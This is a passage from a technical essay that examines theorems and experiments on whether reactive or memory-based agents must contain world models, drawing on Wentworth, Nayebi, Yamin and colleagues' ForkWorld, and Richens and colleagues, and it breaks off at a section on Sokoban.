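Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1994), in *Predictive sufficiency and the use of stored internal state*, replied that reactive robots make predictions too, because some time always passes between sensing and acting, and the robot depends on stored sensor data during that time. In their view, the length of this delay matters more than how abstract the stored information is. They give the example of a vehicle at a traffic light that stays yellow for at least five seconds before turning red. If the vehicle sees green and needs three seconds to react and cross, it can safely go, even if the light changes right afterward. If it sees yellow, it should wait, because it can't know how much of the five seconds is left. By the same reasoning, a latch is safe in the original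 cue-and-junction task, where the goal never moves.

### Resetting and swapping the stores

An experimenter can locate a memory without first deciding where the controller ends. During the delay, the experimenter alters one possible store, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees which way the agent turns. The experimenter can reset the store, so that it has the same content in every trial, or swap its content, so that after a left light it holds what it would have held after a right light, and vice versa.

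If a single latch holds the only trace, resetting it reduces success to 50%, and swapping its contents reduces success to zero. If the latch has no influence, neither change has any effect. A swap is better evidence because a reset may disrupt the controller by putting it into a condition it has never been in. A swap uses only contents that occur in normal trials, so a consistent turn to the wrong side shows that the latch determines the turn.

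An agent may keep the same information in two places. Resetting either one alone may then have no effect, so the experimenter must reset both. One store may also rebuild another after a reset. For example, if a robot's position still depends on the light, input from its sensors could rebuild a trace just removed from its network. The experimenter may therefore have to hold a store at a fixed value until the robot reaches the junction.

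The table gives the results one would expect from each study's description of its agent, together with what the researchers actually did.

| Agent | Change | Expected result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-unload cart (Peshkin and colleagues) | Hold the external bit fixed | Never completes the round trip | Learning results only |
| Robot that turns towards the light (Ziemke and Thieme) | Restore the original connections | No effect | Connections never changed |
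| Robot that turns away from the light (Ziemke and Thieme) | Restore or swap the connections | 50% after restoring, 0% after a swap | Analysis of the network |
| Alternating robot (Chaix-Eichel and colleagues) | Swap the network's activity | Repeats its last turn | Prediction of turns from activity |
| Charging robot (Montebelli and colleagues) | Fix the energy reading | Explores too much or too little | Done, but without a measure of success |
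| Grid agents (Martin and colleagues) | Hide the path | Needs more weights for the same reward | Done |

Flipping the cart's bit only once would be a poor test. If the cart were on its way to the loading point, it would turn back to the unloading point, set the bit again there and head for the loading point as before. It would lose time but still finish the task, because it gets the cue again at each end of the track. In the cue-and-junction task the light never comes back, so a single change is enough for the test.

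The robot that turns towards the light keeps its memory in its position in the corridor, so the experimenter should reset that position. For the robot that turns away from the light, the experimenter should change the connections just after the robot passes the light, before the new connections can alter its path.

The classifier's 100% accuracy on the alternating robot shows that the network's activity contains information about the next turn, but not that the robot uses it. The experimenters could have tested this by copying the activity from a pass that followed a left turn into one that followed a right turn. If the robot had then turned right again, that would have shown that the activity controls the choice.

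Fixing the charging robot's energy showed that the energy level affects its behaviour. But the experimenters measured the robot's paths, not how often it found the charger, and they did not alter its position separately. To test whether its position is the only record of where the charger is, one could carry a fully charged robot to the wrong light. If it is, the robot should circle that light until its energy runs low.

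If an agent still performs above chance after the experimenter resets every candidate store at once, either its sensors can still detect the cue or the experimenter has missed a store.

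## What a successful agent's memory must contain

One bit of memory is enough for the cue-and-junction task because the agent's goal at the junction never changes. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal has to remember more. John Wentworth (2021) used this idea in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem, in which even a constant action can count as a model.

### Storing information for an unknown task

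Wentworth's regulator first sees data x, which carry information about a hidden state s of the world. It keeps only a summary m of the data. It then observes y, which determines its task, and chooses an action using both m and y.

For example, in the corridor with nine lights that are each correct with probability 0.6, the data are the sequence of lights and the hidden state is the correct side. If the agent only has to turn left or right, it needs just one bit of memory at the junction to record which side had more lights. Suppose a sign at the junction can also offer a safe exit. A correct turn earns a reward of 1, a wrong turn earns 0, and the exit earns the amount on the sign. If the sign shows 0.7, the agent should take the exit after a lead of one light, because its belief in the likelier side is only 0.6. After a lead of three lights, its belief is 0.77, so it should turn. An agent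 that stored only the likelier side could not distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the sign either is blank, meaning there is no exit, or shows 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.96. For any two different leads, the best choice differs in at least one of these five tasks. The agent therefore has to distinguish ten cases, since either side can lead by one, three, five, seven or nine lights. It can forget everything else about which of the 512 possible sequences of nine lights it saw, because all sequences with the same lead give the same belief and have the same best choice in every task.

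Wentworth proves that if the later tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows optimal choices corresponds one-to-one to the posterior, which is the agent's belief state after seeing the data.

The proof has two steps. First, if two sets of data give the same posterior, the same choices are correct in every task, so a minimal memory does not distinguish between them. Second, if they give different posteriors, the correct choices differ in at least one task. An agent whose memory was the same after both would choose the same way in that task and be wrong in at least one case.

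The result depends on all of Wentworth's conditions. If nothing limits its memory, the agent may keep all nine lights in order, which is more information than the posterior contains. If the sign always shows 0.7, the agent needs to distinguish only three cases: turn left, turn right and exit. The agent must also choose optimally, because one that accepted slightly worse results could treat leads of seven and nine lights alike. Wentworth also assumes that there is only one optimal strategy, to simplify the proof.

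Many working memory systems do not keep the posterior. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises the memory systems of language-model agents for turning noisy observations, such as those about a user's preferences, into fixed conclusions. Such a system would store "left" whether left led by one light or by nine.

### Where the posterior is

Wentworth concludes that the store has to contain exactly the posterior. The essay *Natural Abstraction* objects that the store alone does not contain it. Suppose that each light were correct with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. The agent would store the same ten cases, but a lead of three lights would now mean a belief of 0.93 instead of 0.77. The rule that reads the store would have to supply the difference, because an agent with that lead and a safe exit worth 0.9 should turn if the lights are correct with probability 0.7 but take the exit if the probability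 is 0.6.

The essay concludes that the store and the rule together must contain the posterior. The designer can build the probabilities into the rule before any data arrive, so the store only has to carry the lead. A latch is similar, since only the rule that reads its two positions connects them with left and right.

The essay also considers stores that are too small for the whole posterior. What such a store should hold depends on its size as well as on the tasks, and a larger store should sometimes leave out information that a smaller one should keep. In one example, the situation has two independent features, one with four possible values and one with five. An action that matches either feature succeeds, except that actions matching the four-valued feature fail 1% of the time. A store with four states should record the four-valued feature, but a store with five states should record the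 five-valued feature and drop the other one entirely.

### Agents that do well without being perfect

Wentworth's theorem applies only to optimal agents. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average, including agents that choose at random. It measures performance by regret, the share of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time when 80% is possible has a regret of 0.25.

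Nayebi's tasks are bets on what would follow a given sequence of actions, such as whether a left turn at the junction would lead to the goal. Take pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that the bet would win with probability at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets the same way and does worse than it could after at least one of them. Let q be the share of cases in which a bet separates the two histories like this but the memory does not. The average regret is then at least

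q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

For example, suppose that a single light is on the correct side 80% of the time, so γ is 0.3. For an agent that never stored the light, q is 1 and the regret is at least 0.375. Such an agent loses exactly this fraction of its possible wins, because it wins 50% of its bets when it could have won 80%, and 0.3/0.8 is 0.375. An agent with an average regret of 0.15 can have the same memory after both lights in at most 40% of cases.

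Bets at even odds reveal little about how strong a belief is. An agent that gives left a 60% chance will bet on left, and so will one that gives it a 77% chance. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test, so these bets cannot reveal the probabilities even if the agent is perfect.

The remedy resembles the sign at the junction. Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K evenly spaced chances. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is an estimate of the event's probability. With ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent with a belief of 0.77 prefers the event to the first eight, which gives an estimate of 0.8. If the average regret is δ, the mean squared error of these estimates is at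 most

2δ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the limit is 0.0025, which means a typical error of at most 0.05. With a single lottery at 50%, the limit is 0.25, and always guessing one half would also meet it.

All of these results depend on which tasks the agent is given. As Nayebi observes, no theorem can show that an agent distinguishes between internal states that its goals never test.

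### Domains that the agent cannot see

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) asked what an agent has to remember if its surroundings may follow one of several sets of rules, called domains, and nobody tells it which. The domain stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent observes everything else that matters. The cue-and-junction task fits if we treat "goal on the left" and "goal on the right" as two domains and the light as evidence about which one applies.

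Domains can differ without the agent having to remember the difference, because one action may be good enough in both. Their first theorem therefore concerns pairs of domains with a shared bottleneck, a state that has two properties:

- In each domain, any agent that is close enough to optimal reaches this state, at a certain time t, with probability at least ρ.
- The good actions in one domain are all different from the good actions in the other. In each domain, every good action is worth at least g more than every other action.

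The junction is a bottleneck of this kind because every successful agent passes through it and must turn left in one domain and right in the other.

Suppose that an agent's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible in every domain and for every goal. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step (a different γ from Nayebi's). Theorem 1 compares the agent's memory at the bottleneck in the two domains by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The theorem gives a lower limit:

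TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · g) in each domain

The proof uses the agent's lost reward to bound its probability of acting wrongly. A wrong action at the bottleneck loses at least g in reward, the agent is there with probability at least ρ, and discounting scales the loss by γᵗ. Since the total loss is at most ε, the agent takes a wrong action at the bottleneck with probability at most η. It therefore chooses one of the first domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first domain, but at most η₂ in the second, where those actions are wrong. The agent sees the same state in both domains and bases its choice on its memory and goal, so only a difference in memory can explain the difference in its choices.

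In the cue-and-junction task, suppose a correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong turn 0, with no discounting. An agent that turns correctly in 95% of trials after each light has an η of 0.05 in both domains, so the distance is at least 0.9. Someone who inspected its memory at the junction could name the light correctly at least 95% of the time. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, the distance is at least 0.2. A reactive agent has no memory, so its distance is zero and it can't be close to optimal in both domains.

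The wall-following robot is not a counterexample. The observed state includes the robot's position, which differs between the domains when the robot reaches the junction, so the domains share no bottleneck.

Theorem 1 shows only that the agent's memory differs between the domains. A latch meets the limit perfectly, with a distance of 1, but is not a world model. Yamin and colleagues also say that the theorem does not identify the rules by which the world moves from state to state.

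### When memory is enough to recover the rules

Their second theorem does concern those rules, but it needs further assumptions. Yamin and colleagues add a set of probe goals, each about a single step. For example, a probe goal might give a reward of 1 if the agent is one cell further up after its next move. The value of pressing a button for this goal is the probability that the button moves the agent up. The theorem assumes that one can calculate this value from the agent's memory for every probe goal and action, with an error of at most e. A second error, d, allows for probe goals that only approximate the questions of interest.

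Under these assumptions, if the agent's memory is the same in two situations, the probabilities for what happens next must be nearly the same in both. They differ by at most 2(e + d) on the questions that the probe goals cover. A rule called a decoder can also recover the approximate probabilities from the memory and a proposed action. One could use the decoder's output to plan if we also assume that small errors in these probabilities cause only small errors in long-term values.

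The main assumption is close to the conclusion, because a memory from which one can calculate the answer to every question about the next step must contain information about that step. An agent can also succeed at its ordinary goals without meeting this assumption, so it can satisfy Theorem 1 without satisfying Theorem 2.

The proof requires little of the agent itself. For each memory state, Yamin and colleagues pick one history that leads to it and define the decoder's output as the true probabilities after that history. The decoder's knowledge of the world therefore comes from whoever constructs it. If there are only two domains, a memory that holds the agent's position and one bit for the domain is enough, because the decoder can look up the rules for that domain. *Natural Abstraction* separates the store from the rule in the same way. This separation doesn't imply that the agent makes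 predictions or plans.

### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems in ForkWorld, a small gridworld. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and reaches a fork after three steps. From the fork, one three-cell arm leads up and another leads down, and the agent's goal is the end of one of them. The agent can press up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. In the normal domain the up and down buttons work as labelled, and in the swapped domain they are reversed. The agent sees its position and its goal but not which domain it is in.

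In ForkWorld, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. It can learn nothing about the domain from the up and down buttons until it reaches the fork, whereas in the cue-and-junction task the light identifies the domain before the agent has to choose. At the fork, the ForkWorld agent can identify the domain by trying a button, and it can try again if it forgets.

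The experimenters trained six kinds of agent, all of them neural networks that learn to estimate the value of each action:

- a memoryless network
- a network with a window of the last three observations and the two actions between them
- a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from step to step, which received only observations
- a recurrent network that also received its own previous action
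- a memoryless "oracle" that received the name of the domain
- a recurrent oracle

The experimenters trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the training with eight random seeds. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to try to predict the domain from each network's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next cell from this activity and the chosen action. A baseline decoder always predicted the most common next cell.

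| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to the fork | Probe accuracy, later visits | Decoder error at the fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Three-step window | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, with actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
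| Oracle | 1.00 | not reported | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent oracle | 0.78 | not reported | not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The three agents with memory did far better than the memoryless one. On the first visit to the fork, the probe could do no better than chance for any agent, because nothing had yet depended on the domain. On later visits, it identified the domain almost perfectly for the agents with memory but stayed at chance for the memoryless one.

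The success rates rest on few independent results. In these tests, each agent always took the action it rated highest, and nothing in ForkWorld is random once the goal and domain are fixed, so each trained network either always succeeds or always fails in a given combination of goal and domain. With eight networks and four combinations, there are 32 results for each kind of agent. The memoryless agents succeeded in 6 and the agents with a three-step window in 28.

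The recurrent oracle received the name of the domain at every step, yet it succeeded in 25 of the 32 cases, the same number as the recurrent network with actions. The decoder could even predict the oracle's next cell at the fork without error. Since the oracle had all the information it needed and still failed in seven cases, the recurrent networks' failures probably had more to do with training than with missing information. Yamin and colleagues offer no explanation for this result.

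The memoryless agent's 0.19 also reflects a failure of training. An agent that committed to one arm for each goal would succeed half the time. According to Yamin and colleagues, the memoryless agents received contradictory training at the fork, and often hesitated there or went back into the corridor until time ran out. They present this as a prediction of Theorem 1, but the theorem is not about learning and gives no reason to expect a success rate below 50%.

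The probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. The experimenters recorded 200 episodes for each combination of goal and domain, but these should all be identical, for the reason just given. They therefore tested the probe largely on copies of the activity they had fitted it to. A classifier with 64 inputs can separate a handful of distinct patterns in almost any way, so the result shows that the activity differs between the domains, but not that the networks represent the domain in a general way.

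The decoder errors are also hard to compare. An ideal agent tries one arm and, if it is wrong, returns to the fork and takes the other. Over the four combinations, it visits the fork six times. On four of those visits it can't know the domain, so even the best decoder gets half of them wrong, for an overall error of 2/6, or 0.33. The three-step window, the most successful agent without the domain's name, has the same error. The recurrent network with observations only may have a lower error because it returned to the fork more often, not because its memory contained a better model.

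### A memoryless agent that beats 50%

Yamin and colleagues state that no memoryless agent can exceed 50% in ForkWorld, even if it chooses at random, because for each goal, pressing up at the fork is right in one domain and wrong in the other. This argument would prove the limit if the agent could choose only once, but it can return to the fork and choose again.

The ceiling does hold for a deterministic reactive agent, which always presses the same button at the fork. In one of the two domains, that button takes it away from its goal. To reach the goal from there, it would have to pass through the fork again, where it would press the same button. All the memoryless agents that Yamin and colleagues tested were deterministic, so the ceiling applied to them.

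A random agent can do better, as one can show by a calculation that is not in their paper. To keep it short, suppose that each arm has only two cells, that there is plenty of time, and that reaching the wrong end ends the episode. When the goal is the upper end, the agent follows two rules:

- One cell below the fork, always press up.
- At the fork and one cell above it, press up with probability p, and otherwise press down.

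When the goal is the lower end, the agent does the reverse. These rules use only its present position and goal, so the agent is a reactive controller.

In the normal domain, the agent can't reach the lower end, because it always moves back up from the cell below the fork. Eventually it presses up twice in a row, starting at the fork, and reaches its goal. This takes 2/p² steps on average.

In the swapped domain, pressing down moves the agent up. If it ever steps below the fork, it presses up and ends the episode at the wrong end. Let S be its chance of success from the fork and T its chance from the cell above. Then

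S = (1 − p) · T

T = (1 − p) + p · S

and so

S = (1 − p)² / (1 − p + p²)

| Agent | Success, normal domain | Success, swapped domain | Mean success | Average steps from the fork, normal domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Random, p = 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Random, p = 1/4 | 1 | 9/13 | 0.85 | 32 |
| Random, p = 1/10 | 1 | 81/91 | 0.95 | 200 |
| One bit of memory | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |

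A smaller p makes the agent press down more often, which suits the swapped domain. In the normal domain, the agent then spends most of its time moving harmlessly between the fork and the cell below. With enough time, a reactive agent can get as close to 100% as we like without ever finding out which domain it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes more generally that randomness can matter for reaching a goal when information is missing.

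An agent with one bit of memory needs far less time. It presses up at the fork, and if this moves it down, it sets the bit and presses down from then on. It reaches the goal in two steps in the normal domain and four in the swapped one.

The real ForkWorld has arms of three cells, which makes random agents slower and less successful. An agent could always press up below the fork, then press up with probability p in every cell from the fork to the last one before the goal. With p = 1/2, its success rates are 1 and 1/4, for a mean of about 63%, and the journey from the fork takes 15 steps on average in the normal domain. With p = 1/4, the rates are 1 and 27/40, for a mean of 84%, but the journey takes 111 steps on average.

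The limit of 50 steps leaves the agent 47 after it reaches the fork. With p = 1/2, it then succeeds in 97% of episodes in the normal domain and 25% in the swapped one, a mean of 61%. With p = 1/4, it usually runs out of time in the normal domain, succeeding in only 34% of episodes, and the mean falls to 51%. The best value of p for this limit is about 0.43, which gives a mean of about 63%. A reactive agent of this kind can therefore beat 50% in ForkWorld as Yamin and colleagues built it, but only modestly.

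### Why Theorem 1 still holds

Theorem 1 concerns expected reward, and every step in ForkWorld reduces the reward. An agent that knew the domain would reach the goal in six steps and score 0.94. The table compares this score with those of agents that don't know the domain, in the full ForkWorld without a time limit or discounting.

| Agent | Score, normal domain | Score, swapped domain | Mean score |
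|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Random, p = 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Random, p = 1/4 | −0.14 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| One bit of memory | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The random agents fall far short of 0.94 in at least one domain, so they are not near-optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Reducing p from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the success rate but halves the score, because the extra steps lower the score more than the extra successes raise it.

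If steps carried no penalty and future rewards were not discounted, a random reactive agent could score arbitrarily close to the best possible. That would not contradict the theorem either, because the bottleneck would lose its second property. An agent that knew the domain could press a wrong button at the fork and go back without lowering its score, so the good actions would no longer be worth more than the others.

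The theorem's standard is too strict for any agent in ForkWorld that doesn't receive the domain's name, because it measures loss relative to an agent that knows the domain from the start. Even an agent with perfect memory has to guess at its first visit to the fork. A wrong guess adds two steps, a penalty of 0.02, so an agent that guesses at random loses 0.01 on average in each domain. The theorem guarantees a difference in memory only if the loss is below half of ρ · γᵗ · g. Here g is at most 0.01, the penalty for standing still for one step, so the loss would have to be below 0.005.

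The differences that the probe found on later visits therefore resemble what Theorem 1 predicts, but they don't test the theorem, because an agent that knew the domain would never return to the fork. A direct test would need a sign in the corridor that showed the domain before the agent reached the fork, as the light does in the cue-and-junction task.

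## Whether long tasks require a world model or planning

An agent can tell two domains apart using a latch that makes no predictions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent must have predictive knowledge if it can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. They offer this as an answer to Brooks, who claimed that the world is its own best model. The success of model-free agents, which learn to act without learning an explicit model, had seemed to fit his claim.

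### Goals, depth and failure rate

In their setting, the world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the full state at every step. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an approximation of all these transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

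The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. An either-or goal consists of several alternative sequences, and the agent only has to complete one. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

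The agent chooses its actions from the goal and the history so far, without randomness. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. Theorem 1 then guarantees that one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

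|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

In the first row, the estimate must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. The fourth row shows that depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible on all goals of depth 501 gives a slightly more precise estimate of the probability than a much better agent does at depth 51. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent may treat a rare event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or performance need to know only the more common transitions.

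### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a trapdoor with probability 0.3 and drops the agent into a cellar, from which it can climb back. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and its either-or goal is one of the following:

- step left first, then fall at most k times in the ten pulls
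- step right first, then fall more than k times

The first step only commits the agent to one of the bets. The agent cannot influence how often the trapdoor opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely one.

| k | Probability of at most k falls | Probability of more than k falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent steps right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more. Dividing the switching point, 3, by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 3/10, which is exactly right here. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. With more pulls, the share of falls varies less from one set of pulls to the next, so the estimate is more precise. Each pull adds two sub-goals and the first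 step adds one, so a goal with ten pulls has a depth of 21.

Like the lotteries in Nayebi's proof, the threshold k provides a scale for measuring the agent's judgement. But Richens and colleagues need a limit on failure for every goal, not just on average.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, which are good only at goals they must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot use such an agent's policy to narrow down any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect.

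For example, if two levers each open the trapdoor with probability 0.9, an agent whose goal is to fall does equally well with either. The same is true if each opens it with probability 0.1. An agent that always pulls the first lever is therefore optimal in both cases, and nobody could tell from its choices which probability is the real one. Its choices show at most that the first lever is no worse than the second.

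A myopic agent differs from a reactive controller. A reactive rule such as "always go right" can lead to a distant goal, and an agent with an excellent memory may still optimize only for the next step.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices among goals. The table gives the average error for some of these tests.

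| Depth setting of the test goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For any one agent, using deeper test goals soon stops reducing the error. The reported error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2) across agents with different amounts of experience, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stays at or below 4%. An agent that can handle goals four times as deep by this measure yields about half the error.

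All the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, which suggests that it often works when the average failure rate is low.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, however. Each built an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose actions, although the recovery procedure had no access to that model. The error that remains at great depth probably comes from the agents' own models. With 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but not that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

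### From a policy to a model

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem covers only fully observed worlds, and that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent "knows". The conference record gives the paper a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but the proof supports "contain" better than "need", because it shows that an outsider with the policy could calculate the probabilities, not how the agent produces its choices.

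How much an agent's behavior reveals about its world depends heavily on the range of goals it pursues. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic reactive policy for a single goal is one of 5²⁰ possible tables, so it can carry at most about 46 bits of information. The world may have up to 400 independent transition probabilities, so an observer who saw the agent pursue one goal could learn little about them.

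The assumption of competence is just as important. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent at a set of goals in the real world, one can construct a false model in which the same policy would be competent. For example, an agent that always steps left in the lever task behaves like a competent agent in a world where the trapdoor never opens. The policy alone does not identify the world, so someone has to check separately that the agent achieves its goals. Without this check, the recovered model may only rationalise what the agent does, like the beliefs an observer can attribute to a doorstop.

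*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) starts from an agent's values, which contain more information than its policy. Many agents learn these values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action for each goal. Each goal gives an equation that links an action's value to the probabilities of its results. With enough suitable goals, only one set of probabilities satisfies all the equations, and if the values are exact, that set is the true one. The paper also reports that agents trained on only a few goals often encode the dynamics with high precision, even though the goals did not cover all the states. This method requires access to the agent's internals, whereas the method of Richens and colleagues requires only its choices. Yamin and colleagues looked for the model in what the agent's memory retains of its history.

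### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, removes two of the theorem's assumptions. His version allows agents to choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. This method of proof requires the limit because nothing can be learned from the choices of an agent that always tosses a coin between the two bets, yet such an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate.

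Random agents also reveal less. For m tries of the action in question, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a goal of depth 51 contains 25 tries, and the limit is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that the either-or goals can be much simpler than those in the original proof. For deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

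In his extension to partly observed worlds, the agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities even if all the states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals concern the real states, which the agent can reach without noticing. In the lever task, a blind agent can choose its bet, which is its only decision that depends on P, and then act at random. Random action will eventually bring it back to the lever as often as necessary.

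Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned observations instead, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The theorem therefore has little bearing on tasks with a hidden cue, such as the light in the cue-and-junction task. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a wrong turn at the junction ends the trial. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

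### Whether a reactive agent can meet the theorem's conditions

Suppose a hub has two doors, one to room A and one to room B, and each room's only exit leads back to the hub. The agent's goal is to visit A and then B. It sees which room it is in, and the goal stays the same throughout.

A deterministic reactive agent takes the same door from the hub every time, so it never visits one of the rooms and always fails. An agent with one bit of memory, set when it enters room A, completes the task in two trips. An agent that tosses a coin at the hub also succeeds eventually, but it needs four trips on average, two to reach A and another two to reach B. It succeeds within two trips only a quarter of the time.

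Richens and colleagues set no time limit on reaching a state "eventually", so the coin-flipper would have a failure rate of zero for this goal. But their goals also include some with strict timing, such as going to A on the first trip and to B on the second. A reactive agent that chooses A with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The agent with one bit of memory always succeeds, so any reactive agent has a failure rate of at least 3/4. If the agent must alternate strictly for six trips, its failure rate is at least 98%.

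Neither theorem applies to any reactive agent in this world. Theorem 1 covers only deterministic agents, and a deterministic reactive agent fails completely here. The version for random agents requires a failure rate below 1/2, which no reactive agent achieves here. Small changes to the set-up would allow a reactive agent to qualify. It could visit A and then B if it could see which door it had just come through, or if someone changed its instruction to "visit B" after it had been to A. The record of the visit to A would be in the agent's position in the first case and in the instruction in the second.

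The proof uses less demanding goals. Richens and colleagues define their agents as acting on the whole history because sequences of sub-goals generally require it, but their appendix shows that an agent doesn't have to count its falls in the lever task. After the first step, the best policy is to return to the lever and pull it, however many times the trapdoor has opened, so the action depends only on the current state and the goal. The agent still has to distinguish the first step from later ones, which it could do with a clock.

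A random reactive agent can succeed at these goals without even the clock, although the argument for this appears in neither paper. Suppose that the agent starts in the room with the lever and that stepping left first gives it the better chance of success. If it always stepped left in that room, it would never pull the lever. But it could step left there 99% of the time, choose any action at random otherwise, and act at random everywhere else. It would then make the right first step at least 99% of the time and, since there is no time limit, eventually complete all its pulls. It would achieve at least 99% of the best possible success rate on every goal in the proof, provided that its rule picks the right first step for each one.

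Cifuentes's proof then applies to this agent, so one can calculate the transition probabilities from its policy even though it has no internal state. These probabilities are encoded in the way its first step depends on the goal, and training or a designer must have put them there. The agent therefore has a model, in the sense that Richens and colleagues use, without having memory. Having memory doesn't imply having a model either, since a latch can store a state without a model.

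### Plans stored as tables

An agent can also act on the results of planning without doing any planning itself. In 1987 the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans" for robots in unpredictable surroundings. A planner works out in advance what the robot should do in every situation it might meet, so the robot only has to recognise the situation and carry out the stored response. If something pushes the robot off course, the plan also has a response for the situation it ends up in. By the definitions used here, such a robot is a reactive controller, and it doesn't predict anything while it acts.

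Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that the plan would usually be far too large. If a situation consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, a table covering every situation has about a million entries. With 100 facts, it has about 10³⁰. A short rule can sometimes replace the table, as "always go right" does in a corridor of any length, but most possible tables have no such rule.

Ginsberg's objection helps explain why an agent with many goals might use a model. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table with an entry for every goal and state would be impractically large even at modest depths. By contrast, the dynamics of the experimental world, which has 20 states and 5 actions, fit into at most 500 numbers. A controller of realistic size has to compute its responses from something compact, and a model combined with a planning procedure is an obvious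 candidate. This argument is about the controller's size and is not part of any of the proofs, which apply to an enormous table as well as to a small program.

### Learned planning in Sokoban

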